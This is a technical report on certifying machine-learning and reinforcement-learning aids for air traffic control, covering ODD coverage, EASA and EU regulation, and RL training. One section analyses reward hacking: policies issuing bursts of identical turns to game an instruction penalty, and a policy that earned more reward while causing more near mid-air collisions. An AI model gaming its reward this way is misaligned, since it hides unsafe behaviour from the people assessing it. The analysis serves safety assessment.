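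Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of small units to tests of the whole system. EASA's process for machine learning looks like a W because it has two descents and two rounds of verification, one for the trained model and one for the version that will run in service. For an aid that suggests how to resolve conflicts, the steps would be roughly these:

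1. Write requirements for the learned component, including its ODD and the error rate that the system's safety assessment allows it.
2. Collect and label the data, check them against the ODD, and set aside a test set.
3. Choose the type of model, the training method and the measures of success.
4. Train the model.
5. Test the trained model on the cases set aside.
6. Convert the model into the software and hardware that controllers will use.
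7. Repeat the tests on the converted model and integrate it into the larger system.
8. Check independently that the data and learning steps were sound and that the component meets its requirements.

The second round of tests is necessary because conversion can change the output. Suppose the trained network scores "turn left" at 0.501 and "turn right" at 0.499. If the operational computer stores scores in steps of 1/256 to save memory, both become 0.5, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines which way the aircraft turns.

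Developers can still trace a requirement to a part of the ODD, that part to the data collected for it, and the data to a training run and its test results. But they can't trace the requirement to specific parts of the trained network, as they could to lines of code in conventional software, so they have to rely on the test results to show that it is met. The earlier links are also hard to make. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into an ODD and then into a network while keeping all three traceable.

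The process suits a model that learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because an RL policy generates its own training data as it acts in a simulator.

### An ODD for a conflict resolution aid

EASA distinguishes the ODD of the learned component from the operational domain of the whole system. For instance, a conflict resolution aid may have to stay on the controller's screen during a radar outage while a conventional program blocks the network's advice. The outage is then inside the system's operational domain but outside the network's ODD.

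An ODD for the network in an en route sector might begin like this. All the values are invented.

| Parameter | Declared range |
|---|---|
| Traffic density | Up to 20 aircraft in the sector |
| Aircraft types | Jets and turboprops with known climb performance; no drones or balloons |
| Altitude | 25,000 to 41,000 feet |
| Wind | Up to 150 knots, with a forecast error of up to 20 knots |
| Surveillance quality | Position error of up to 0.1 nautical miles; an update at least every 8 seconds |
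| Weather avoidance | Up to 3 aircraft off their cleared routes |
| Pilot response | Turn begins within 30 seconds of the instruction |

The numbers matter because each one limits the error in the network's information about the traffic. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers just over a mile between updates 8 seconds apart. If the wind forecast is wrong by 20 knots, the predicted position five minutes ahead may be wrong by 1.7 miles, a third of the separation minimum.

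The declared conditions need to cover combinations of parameters as well as their ranges, because some combinations are impossible and others are harder than either condition alone. A turboprop and an altitude of 41,000 feet are both in the table, but few turboprops can fly that high. A system may be able to manage twenty aircraft, or three aircraft avoiding storms, but the developers might have to exclude the two conditions together. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the list of parameters and ranges the taxonomy and the relations between them the ontology. It describes the relations as almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on complex processes such as weather.

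Somebody must also be able to tell when the traffic has left the ODD. Counting aircraft is easy, but nobody knows the error of a wind forecast until the wind has been measured, or a pilot's response time until the pilot has responded to an instruction. For these two limits, developers have to rely on past statistics.

### Counting the cells

The obvious way to check that tests cover an ODD is to divide each parameter into bins and test every combination. Ten parameters with ten bins each give

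10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10¹⁰

or ten billion cells. If each cell needs one run of a sector simulation and a run takes a minute, the job takes 19,000 processor-years. Recorded traffic would not help much. Even if every one of the 411,867 encounters behind the 2008 American encounter model fell in a different cell, they would fill 0.004% of the grid.

Fast simulations can still cover ten parameters. At a hundredth of a second per run, 1,000 processors would finish ten billion runs in 28 hours. But each new parameter multiplies the number of runs by ten. The American model has 16 variables for two aircraft, and with ten bins for each, the same processors would need about 3,200 years. A sector with 15 aircraft, each described by six numbers for its position, altitude, speed, heading and climb rate, has 90 parameters and 10⁹⁰ cells, which is more than any computer will ever cover.

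Ten bins are also coarse. If the distance between two aircraft can be up to 50 miles, the closest bin runs from 0 to 5 miles. One test at 4.9 miles then marks the cell as covered, even if nobody has tested the aid at half a mile.

Testers of conventional software often settle for covering every pair of bins from different parameters. Ten parameters with ten bins each have 4,500 such pairs, and one test covers 45 of them, so at least 100 tests are needed, which is very few. But these tests can miss failures that need three or more conditions at once. The ACAS X failure that Lee and colleagues found involved a turn, two changes of climb rate and a pilot's delay.

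### Verifiable coverage of a collision avoidance system

EASA expects developers to test a model across its entire ODD with sufficient completeness, but its guidance does not specify how to show this. In *ForMuLA*, a joint project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, EASA proposed dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. EASA and Collins demonstrated this for only two categories, mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result by eye. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) give this account in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They turned the idea into a numerical test at DLR, the German Aerospace Center.

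They first combine related parameters where possible and work out how the rest depend on each other. Next, they exclude combinations that cannot occur or cannot matter, and divide what remains into cells. A cell counts as covered if at least one simulated state falls inside it. Coverage is

r = covered cells / required cells

and the test is complete only when r = 1. Any empty cells become a list of scenarios to run next.

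Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS, a research system related to ACAS X that gives advice only on climbing and descending. Five variables describe its situation: the relative altitude (100 bins), the aircraft's own climb rate (32), the other aircraft's climb rate (32), the time to closest approach (60) and the previous advisory (9). Together they give 55,296,000 cells. The data contained 1.97 million states recorded in earlier simulations.

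The researchers cut the grid in two stages. They first reduced the previous advisory and the other aircraft's climb rate to one bin each, which left 192,000 cells. They justified this partly by noting that the other aircraft flew level in all their scenarios. Then they applied two constraints. One excludes altitude differences too large to close in the time left:

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 τ/60)

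Here h_max is in feet, τ is the time to closest approach in seconds, 100 feet is the vertical limit of an NMAC, and 3,200 feet per minute is the fastest permitted climb or descent. Six seconds before closest approach, only altitude differences of up to 420 feet matter. At about 26 seconds or more, the whole range up to 1,500 feet matters. The other constraint excludes aircraft that are already moving apart vertically.

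| Grid | Cells | Cells containing data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | At most 58,095 | At most 0.1% |
| Two variables reduced to one bin | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Both constraints applied | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The limits in the first row follow from the paper's figures but do not appear in the paper. Since the other aircraft always flew level, each of the 6,455 covered cells can correspond to at most nine cells in the full grid, one for each previous advisory.

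Low coverage was expected because nobody had designed the old simulations to fill the grid. The useful result is the list of 74,415 empty cells. The size of a dataset is also a poor guide to its coverage, since nearly two million states left more than 97% of the required cells empty.

The paper's claim that the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination is harder to accept. By far the largest cut, from 55 million cells to 192,000, came from removing two variables that matter a great deal in collision avoidance. In the ACAS X failure found by Lee and colleagues, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's delay, and the system then reversed its previous advisory. A grid that omits the previous advisory cannot distinguish that situation from a first alert.

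The second constraint has a different problem because aircraft that are moving apart are safe if the system does nothing, but a wrong instruction could bring them together. Suppose an aircraft is 200 feet below another and descending at 500 feet per minute, 15 seconds before the closest point, when the system wrongly tells it to climb. The pilot takes five seconds to respond, by which time the gap is 242 feet, then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute for ten seconds. The aircraft gains 250 feet, which puts it at almost the same altitude as the other. The constraint removes this cell as non-critical, so the tests could miss an induced NMAC.

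Putting the cells back would fix both problems but make the grid larger. Stefani and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and acknowledge that covering a cell shows only that somebody tested it, not that the system behaved correctly there.

### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

Instead of asking experts to write the ODD and then looking for data to fill it, Christensen and colleagues, also at DLR, start with the data and draw the ODD around them. Each recorded state xᵢ gives every other state x a score for how close it is:

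αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The score is 1 at the recorded state and falls towards 0 with distance, and the matrix Σᵢ sets how quickly. The scores from all N recorded states combine into one:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded states give a new one scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers hold back some recorded states and choose a value that wrongly excludes at most a stated share of them, here 10%. If developers know certain states should be outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby scores until the combined scores of those states are well below the threshold.

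The method's main advantage is that it can leave gaps in the data out of the ODD. A simpler approach is to draw the smallest convex shape that contains all the recorded states, but this shape also encloses any hole in the middle. In one test, the researchers removed a region from the collision avoidance data. The convex shape wrongly counted 54.7% of the points in that region as part of the ODD, compared with 4.2% for the new method. The new method's error fell to 0.55% when the researchers supplied the region's points as known exclusions.

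They then compared the derived ODDs with the known ones for vertical and horizontal versions of a collision avoidance system, using a million test states for each.

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states used | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of accepted states that belong to the known ODD | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Share of the known ODD's test states accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

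So a state that the method accepts is almost certainly inside the known ODD, but the method rejects about four in ten valid states for the vertical system and more than half for the horizontal one. The recorded data contain no states from large parts of the known ODD. Rejecting valid states is a cautious error, because the system would not operate in some conditions it was designed for. In air traffic control, however, each rejection returns work to a controller, possibly at a busy moment.

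The method also covers unusual conditions least well. Recorded states with close neighbours get the widest scores, and isolated states get much narrower ones. If the data contain a single emergency descent, the derived ODD may include that exact descent and almost nothing around it. The 10% of valid states that the threshold may exclude will probably be unusual too.

Deriving the ODD from data also makes a completeness check easier to pass, because data will naturally cover a region drawn around them. The check is informative only if someone compares the region with the traffic the sector actually gets. Christensen and colleagues warn that dense data do not mean safe conditions. The ODD will include dangerous situations that appear often in the recordings and exclude safe ones that never appear. They see the method as support for expert judgement and as one piece of evidence in a larger safety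 case.

### Complete data and representative data

EASA asks for data that are both complete and representative, and these requirements are in tension. A complete dataset covers the whole ODD, while a representative one contains each kind of situation about as often as it occurs in operation.

Suppose an emergency descent crosses another aircraft's path in one encounter in a million. A representative dataset of a million encounters has a 37% chance of containing no such case. Developers who want to be sure of a thousand cases must add them from a simulator, and the dataset then contains about a thousand times too many. A model trained on it may predict emergency descents where there are none and suggest needless turns.

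Developers can keep separate datasets for the two purposes. Alternatively, if they know how often the added cases occur in practice, they can weight them as Durand and colleagues suggest.

With every method that the MLEAP study tested for EASA, experts still had to interpret the results to judge whether the data were complete. In data for a conflict resolution aid, a situation might be missing because the sector never gets that kind of traffic, because the recording was faulty or because controllers prevent it from arising. Only the first kind of gap is harmless, but counting empty cells does not distinguish it from the other two.

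### Why a covered ODD can still hide rare failures

Suppose developers test one randomly chosen state in each of the 76,416 required cells of the VerticalCAS grid, and the system fails in one state in 100,000 throughout the grid. The expected number of failures is 0.76, so there is a 47% chance of seeing none. In that case, coverage would be 100%, but the test would have missed a failure rate far higher than any target for collisions.

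More tests per cell would help, but a cell describes a single moment, and many failures develop over time. The ACAS X failure took 36 seconds. Testers could have covered every cell it passed through, using other encounters, without ever testing that sequence. A grid of sequences would be far larger than a grid of moments. Two aircraft that can each choose among three climb rates every five seconds can follow 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, sequences in 35 seconds from one starting point.

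Coverage also treats all cells alike, whereas risk depends on how often each one occurs and how badly the system behaves there. Stefani and colleagues would let developers drop very improbable combinations if the authority agrees. This saves effort, but it could exclude the riskiest cells if the system's accidents are expected to come from improbable combinations. The authority would need to know both how unlikely the dropped cells are and how severe a failure in them could be.

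Finally, a rare hazard may depend on something that is not one of the ODD's parameters. In the free-flight study by Blom and colleagues, most of the risk came from the failure of a communication system that both aircraft used. Tests could fully cover an ODD that lists only positions, speeds and weather without including that failure once. Checking coverage of the ODD is still worthwhile because it finds whole untested regions with less effort than a search for failures would take, but it does not replace the simulation methods that estimate how often the system fails.

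### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

As of December 2026, EASA's framework for AI is partly published guidance and partly proposals. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2, which range from assistance to automatic action under human oversight. EASA offers the paper as an aid to approval until formal rules exist and may apply its contents to an individual project, but following it does not guarantee approval. The paper's two worked examples from air traffic management, neither of which chooses how to resolve a conflict, are a model that predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend, and tools for spacing arrivals by time.

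The formal rules began with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. It sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at levels 1 and 2. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), it covers systems that learn from data, including by supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from patterns in unlabelled data).

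Comments closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had not yet published its responses, Ryan (2026) reported from the agency's AI conference in Cologne in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026, which matters more to air traffic control because it would fit the general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for this work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including those on air traffic service providers, controllers' licences and ground equipment.

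EASA added reinforcement learning (RL) to its guidance in June 2026 with Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. The new issue also adds symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and facts, and explores level 3 (advanced automation), including operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The consultation ended on 12 August. EASA describes the paper as a "vector of exploration", and the terms of reference base the present rulemaking on Issue 02. A developer with an RL system can therefore use Proposed Issue 03 to see what EASA is considering, but not as a settled route to approval.

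| Document | Status | Learning methods | AI levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024; guidance only | Machine learning, including deep learning | 1 and 2 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed March 2026; responses pending in September | Includes supervised and unsupervised learning | 1 and 2 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation closed August 2026 | Adds RL and symbolic AI | Adds level 3 |

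An RL system that only suggests turns to a controller is level 1, so its level of autonomy is within the scope of the proposed rules, but EASA has only begun to address its method of learning. Much more guidance would be available for a supervised model that makes the same suggestions.

### The industry standard

Regulators usually leave detailed engineering methods to industry standards, such as DO-278A for conventional ground software. EUROCAE and the American body SAE are writing an equivalent for machine learning, which will cover both airborne and ground systems. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983.

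The standard has taken a long time. The working group published a statement of concerns about existing standards in December 2020 and a taxonomy of AI four years later. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026 and a group meeting on 7 December. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow by 30 June 2027.

A separate report on reinforcement learning (RL) should also be ready by June 2027, and will examine what ED-324 lacks for RL. This gap analysis will identify missing methods but not supply them, so developers of RL systems will probably have to wait longer for an agreed standard. Until then, they can propose their own methods to an authority, which must judge each case without a common benchmark.

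### How the EU AI Act reaches air traffic control

The EU's AI Act has detailed requirements for high-risk systems, on matters such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. They apply directly to recruitment software, for example, but not to certified aviation products. For aviation, Article 108 amends the EU's main civil aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes rules about AI systems that are safety components. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to that duty.

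Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, extended the duty. It entered into force on 27 July, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). The original Act already covered the rules on air traffic services and their equipment. The new regulation adds the same paragraph to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, on areas such as aircrew, aerodromes, and controller licensing and training. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary with the legal text, describes this as a technical correction that leaves aviation's existing authorities and procedures in place.

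The words "taken into account" give EASA room to adapt the requirements, and its guidance on data is stricter than the Act. The Act requires data to be complete "to the best extent possible", whereas EASA seeks coverage of the whole ODD. In an approval, a developer who cannot fill every cell of the grid might satisfy the Act's wording by explaining why some are empty, but would still need EASA to accept that the data are complete enough.

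Another boundary is whether a system counts as a "safety component". A conflict resolution aid almost certainly does, because bad advice can put aircraft on converging paths. A European version of SMART would be harder to classify. Its developers could argue that it only plans traffic flows, while an assessor could point to the workload that a bad forecast creates.

### Approval of ground equipment

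European equipment for air traffic control needs approval whether or not it contains AI. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) updates the guidance for the two regulations that govern that approval. Regulation 2023/1768 covers the certification and declaration of equipment, and Regulation 2023/1769 covers the organisations that design or produce it.

The procedure depends on what the equipment does. EASA certifies equipment that controllers use to communicate with pilots or to keep aircraft apart. Approved organisations can declare that their communication, navigation and surveillance equipment, such as radar, complies with the specifications. Most other equipment needs only a statement of compliance. A conflict resolution aid would therefore need a certificate from EASA, while a tool that forecasts traffic flow would probably need only a statement.

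This arrangement puts the strictest checks where a wrong output is most dangerous, but the technical specifications behind the certificates were written for conventional equipment. EASA is updating them, and its consultation list shows a proposal open for comment from 12 December 2025 to 11 March 2026. The update is part of a separate rulemaking task from the one on AI. Until the two are aligned, an applicant with a learned aid would have to agree with EASA, case by case, how learning assurance fits into equipment certification.

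HUCAN, a European research project on certifying highly automated air traffic systems, addresses this kind of gap. It proposes planning for certification during design, so that developers do not discover after years of work that they lack evidence an authority needs. This could be especially useful for learned systems, because data not recorded during training may be impossible to reconstruct later. The method is a research proposal and does not give an applicant a legal route to approval.

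### The American roadmap

The FAA has no equivalent of NPA 2025-07. Its main statement of direction is a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-stakes uses, and relies on industry standards where they exist. The delay to ARP6983 therefore affects American developers too. The roadmap also sets no tests that a tool must pass, which is partly why the lawmakers' questions about SMART concerned the FAA's general safety procedures and federal AI policy.

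The roadmap separates learned AI, which developers freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Assessors can test a frozen model and know that controllers will use the same one. If a model keeps learning, earlier test results may no longer apply, so the evidence has to be renewed continually.

Most RL systems proposed for air traffic control would be frozen after training, and so would count as learned AI. Freezing ensures that the policy used in operation is the one that was tested, but it does not make the training simulator any more like real traffic.

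## How reinforcement learning complicates the assurance argument

Learning assurance assumes that someone can inspect what a model learned from. A supervised model has a labelled dataset, which helps developers meet EASA's objectives. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), these include quantified bounds on errors in new cases and verification against a formal specification. An RL policy is trained with only a simulator and a reward, so developers have no labelled dataset to inspect.

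### Training a policy to separate two aircraft

*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example run on the simulation platform of Project Bluebird, a British research partnership on AI controllers. Two Boeing 757s cross an artificial sector at 30,000 feet. Each episode (one simulated run) lasts up to 30 minutes, in steps of six seconds.

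At every step the policy receives ten numbers. Four describe each aircraft: the turn it needs to reach its next route point, the turn to the point after that, its distance from the route's centreline and the time since its last instruction. The other two are the distance and bearing from one aircraft to the other. The policy then picks one of five actions, which are to do nothing or to turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right. The simulator moves the aircraft and returns a reward:

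reward = 1.0 × route + 0.3 × instruction + 2.0 × separation

route = exp(−(c/6)²) − 1

instruction = n/10 − 1 if n < 10, otherwise 0

separation = −(1 − D/150) exp(−(m/5)²)

Here c is an aircraft's distance from its route, n is the number of steps since the last instruction, D is the current distance between the two aircraft, and m is the smallest distance predicted between them if nobody gives another instruction. All distances are in nautical miles. The penalty per step is 0.94 for an aircraft 10 miles off its route and 1.2 for two aircraft 60 miles apart on a collision course. One instruction adds a penalty of 1.65 over the following minute. At the end of the episode, the policy receives 5 points if the aircraft reach the correct exits, 5 if they stay inside the sector and 5 if each aircraft gets fewer than 30 instructions, plus 20 more if all three conditions are met.

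Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total,

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is 0.99. A reward 100 steps away therefore counts for 37% of its value.

The policy is a neural network with about 5,200 adjustable numbers, and it outputs a probability for each action. Carvell and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method. A second network, called the critic, predicts the total reward from each state. If the reward that follows an action beats the prediction, the difference, called the advantage A, is positive and training makes the action more likely. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, write out the quantity that each update maximises:

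L = E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)]

ρ = new probability of the action / old probability of the action

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the value Aziz and Wei use, raising the probability of a good left turn from 10% increases the objective only up to 12%. This stops one lucky batch of episodes from changing the policy drastically. Carvell and colleagues first trained the policy without the separation term for 2 million steps, so that it learned to navigate. They then added the term and trained for 30 million steps, or about 100,000 episodes.

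### Why researchers want to use RL

Keeping aircraft apart takes a series of decisions under uncertainty. A turn now limits what a controller can do five minutes later, and neither the wind nor the pilot's response is fully predictable. Alvarez, Brittain and Young (2024), in *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management*, argue that classical path planners handle this poorly, because many assume that each action has a known result and others take too long to replan in flight. An RL policy is trained under uncertainty, and most of the computing is done before the aircraft take off. *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019), an early study of en route separation with several learning aircraft, gave speed as a reason for using RL, since a trained policy can respond without simulating the future of each candidate route. Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues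 (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*, add that RL scales to problems too large for older methods.

The safety argument for reinforcement learning is that a simulator can train a policy on hazards that nobody would create in the air. Alvarez and colleagues gave their simulated air taxis random battery charges, enough for flights of 2 to 41 minutes. Some of the taxis ran out of energy, and the policy could learn from those failures to divert.

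These arguments are good for heavy traffic but weaker where engineers can already solve the problem from an explicit model, as they did for ACAS X. The FAA's TCAS office sponsored research on neural-network versions of ACAS X. Alvarez and colleagues report that these did not match the published standards' balance of safety and alerts, even with the same training environment and encounter models.

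Recent results cover denser traffic than the two-aircraft example. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, steered one aircraft through as many as 48 others, using a policy that can represent several different solutions. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, trained two delivery companies' drone fleets separately and flew them on shared routes near Dallas. Aziz and Wei adjusted the speeds of up to 20 air taxis. The distance used to define an NMAC ranges from 100 metres for the drones to 200 metres for Li and colleagues.

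| Study | Traffic | Test episodes | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvell and colleagues | 2 airliners | 100 | 1 loss of separation |
| Li and colleagues, densest traffic | 1 aircraft among 48 | 1,000 | Loss of separation in 2.8% of episodes, NMAC in 1.2% |
| Aziz and Wei, best overall version | Up to 20 air taxis | 1,000 | 0.002 NMACs and 11 minutes of lost separation per episode |
| Sharifi and colleagues, unequal drones | 20 drones, two fleets | 300 | 0.22 NMACs per episode |

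The learned policies usually beat the alternatives. Two rule-based drone fleets had 0.77 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode, compared with 0.22 for fleets using learned policies. The lower rate is still about one NMAC per 12 flight hours, although the routes were designed to create bottlenecks and there was no separate collision avoidance system. The "near-zero" NMACs are also less reassuring given the 11 minutes of lost separation, summed over all pairs of aircraft.

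Carvell and colleagues recorded one loss of separation in 100 episodes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%. Their policy also gave two aircraft 81 instructions per episode, or one every 22 seconds, well over its target of fewer than 30 per aircraft. These experiments are useful for comparing training methods but far too small and artificial to support a safety target.

### Assurance without a dataset

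*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts an existing assurance method for machine learning to RL. The original method assesses whether the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the RL version, these criteria apply mostly to the simulator, which has to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the operating conditions. Instead of datasets, the developers produce a training plan and an internal test plan. An independent team writes a verification plan, which the developers don't see.

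The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time and spent an average of 16 steps in unsafe zones. The independent team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the time in unsafe zones rose to 23 steps, so the vehicle failed two requirements it had apparently met.

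The original pass was already weak evidence, because a result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of 57% to 63%, and an average of 16 steps does not show that every mission stayed below 20. The targeted trials were still the right approach, because they did not depend on which states the policy usually reached by itself.

Imrie and colleagues also identify a circularity. Developers set the data requirements before they design the reward, but the reward affects which states the policy explores and therefore whether its experience meets those requirements.

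### The reward in place of requirements

A reward contains safety judgements that nobody wrote down as requirements. Carvell and colleagues' reward, for example, penalises taking an aircraft out of the sector more heavily than letting two jets pass head-on without separation. None of the end-of-episode bonuses depends on separation. A policy that takes an aircraft out of the sector loses 25 points, because it misses both the bonus for staying inside and the bonus for meeting all three criteria. Two jets that pass head-on are within 5 miles of each other for about six steps, and the separation term deducts at most 2 points per step, so the policy loses at most about 12 points.

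Because of discounting, 25 points are worth 12 when they are 73 steps away. In the last seven minutes of an episode, staying in the sector can therefore be worth more than avoiding a brief loss of separation, while earlier in the episode it is worth less. Nobody would write a requirement in which the priority between the two depends on the time left. The total penalty for a conflict that is predictable from far away is much more than 12, because every step of the approach adds to it, but it may not exceed 12 if the conflict becomes predictable only late.

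Sharifi and colleagues' reward has a plainer example. An NMAC costs 1 point, and so does failing to finish the delivery within 18 minutes.

The penalty for instructions reduced the number given by Carvell and colleagues' navigation policy from 113 to 14.5 per episode, but it too had an unintended effect. The penalty fades over a minute and restarts with each instruction, so seven turns in consecutive steps incur a penalty of 3.5 points, while the same turns spaced a minute apart incur 11.6. The policy learned to give bursts of identical instructions, such as "turn right 10 degrees" seven times in a row. The researchers used a program to merge such a burst into a single 70-degree turn, which halved the number of instructions. The program queries the policy repeatedly while simulated time is paused. This never happened in training, so assessors would have to test the policy and the program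 together.

Such effects are mild cases of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. More serious cases can be hard to see in an average reward. In the densest traffic Li and colleagues tested, their policy's mean reward consisted of −95.8 for efficiency and −1.98 for safety. A PPO policy had five times as many NMACs, but its safety reward was only 0.16 lower. It had also earned slightly more reward than the safer policy during training, so a developer who chose between them on that basis would have picked the more dangerous one.

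Aziz and Wei suspect something similar in their largest network, which kept aircraft closest to their preferred speeds but also had the most near mid-air collisions (NMACs). It may have learned mainly to maximize the speed reward, which is available at nearly every step.

### Experience that depends on the policy

Early in training, the policy turns aircraft almost at random, which sends them all over the sector. Later it keeps them apart, and because PPO discards old experience after each update, it then trains on few losses of separation. If 30% of early episodes contain a loss of separation but only 1% of late ones do, the last 1,000 episodes contain ten examples of how to recover from one. A log of every state visited since training began would show good coverage of the ODD, even though the final network may no longer handle many of those states well. Assessors therefore need the log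 broken down by stage of training.

Generalisation bounds are also hard to apply, because each update changes the policy and therefore the traffic it has to handle. Freezing the policy and running new tests avoids this problem, but the 3/n limit then applies again.

Changing the route structure can affect performance as much as changing the policy. Aziz and Wei trained their policies on two routes crossing at random angles, then tested them on layouts not used in training. Where three routes merged, the best version had 30 seconds of lost separation per episode. On randomly generated routes with one bend each, it had 26 minutes. Speed control alone may be unable to prevent many of those losses, so poor generalisation may not explain the whole difference.

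### The simulator as part of the specification

A supervised model trained on recorded tracks inherits the errors in the recordings, whereas reinforcement learning can steer a policy towards a simulator's errors, because actions that turn out better in simulation than in reality earn more reward. Suppose a policy chooses among 27 actions, as Li and colleagues' does, and all are equally good in reality. If the simulated value of each action is off by a random amount, the action that looks best will be overrated by about two standard deviations of that error on average.

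If simulated pilots turn at once and every instruction reduces the reward, a policy can earn more by waiting in case a conflict resolves itself. A real crew that takes 30 seconds to start the turn flies another 4 nautical miles at 480 knots, which is most of the separation minimum. Aziz and Wei assume that aircraft exchange position data without error, so training under that assumption doesn't reward a policy for leaving a margin for bad data.

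The length of a simulation's time step can affect how many NMACs it detects. Li and colleagues describe steps of about 30 seconds and traffic at 800 kilometres an hour, so each aircraft would move 6.7 kilometres per step. A simulator that checked distances only at each step would miss 97% of head-on passes within 200 metres. Their actual steps were probably shorter, because an average flight of 302 steps would otherwise cover 2,000 kilometres in an airspace 400 kilometres wide. An assessor would have to establish the actual step length before relying on the NMAC count.

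Developers can vary uncertain values, such as response times, during training and test the policy in a second simulator written by other people. Both help, but only with errors the two simulators do not share.

### Random seeds and other learners

Training starts from random weights and samples random actions, so two runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce different policies. Aziz and Wei trained each version with three seeds, and Sharifi and colleagues used five. Both report averages, which are suitable for judging a training method, but an authority approves a single network. An average of 0.22 NMACs over five runs could mean 0.22 in every run, or none in four runs and 1.1 in the fifth.

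A developer will naturally submit the best training run, and then has to test it on new episodes, because the best of several noisy results is usually partly luck. Each retraining is a new run that could turn out bad. Even if all five runs had been good, the developer could only conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 45% of future runs would be bad.

Other learning systems add another source of change. Razzaghi and colleagues explain that when each system treats the others as part of its environment, that environment appears to change as they learn. Sharifi and colleagues' drone results show how this can affect safety. With unequal fleets, about three-quarters of the remaining NMACs involved drones from different companies. Replacing one of the two learned policies with fixed rules reduced total NMACs per episode from 0.22 to 0.006 with unequal fleets, and from 0.30 to 0.14 with equal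 drones. Drones that follow fixed rules are presumably easier to learn to avoid, but the rule-based drones also adjusted their speed more than necessary, which may have helped.

Approval of one company's policy would therefore apply only when it operates alongside the policies it was tested with. Five companies make ten pairs to test, and retraining one policy affects four of those pairs. Carvell and colleagues avoid this problem by letting one policy control both aircraft, but the number of inputs then grows with the traffic. Human controllers and pilots would also adapt to a new system, but simulators of the kind used here don't model that.

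### Hazards too rare to learn from

A hazard with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per episode occurs on average once in ten million episodes. The chance of it occurring at least once would be about 1% in the roughly 100,000 episodes that Carvell and colleagues simulated with the separation term, and about 0.1% in Li and colleagues' 10,000 training episodes.

A single encounter with a rare conflict during training would not be enough for the policy to learn the correct response. If the policy initially chooses that response with a probability of 1%, and each update multiplies the probability by at most 1.2, it needs at least 22 updates to reach 50%. With one update per encounter and one encounter per 10 million episodes, this would take about 220 million episodes, unless what the policy learns from more common conflicts also helps with the rare one.

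Now suppose the policy can avoid the hazard entirely by taking a precaution that costs 0.01 reward in every episode, such as a slightly longer route. With p as the probability of the hazard, C as the penalty for it and c as the cost of the precaution, avoidance pays only if

p × C > c

C > 0.01 / 10⁻⁷ = 100,000

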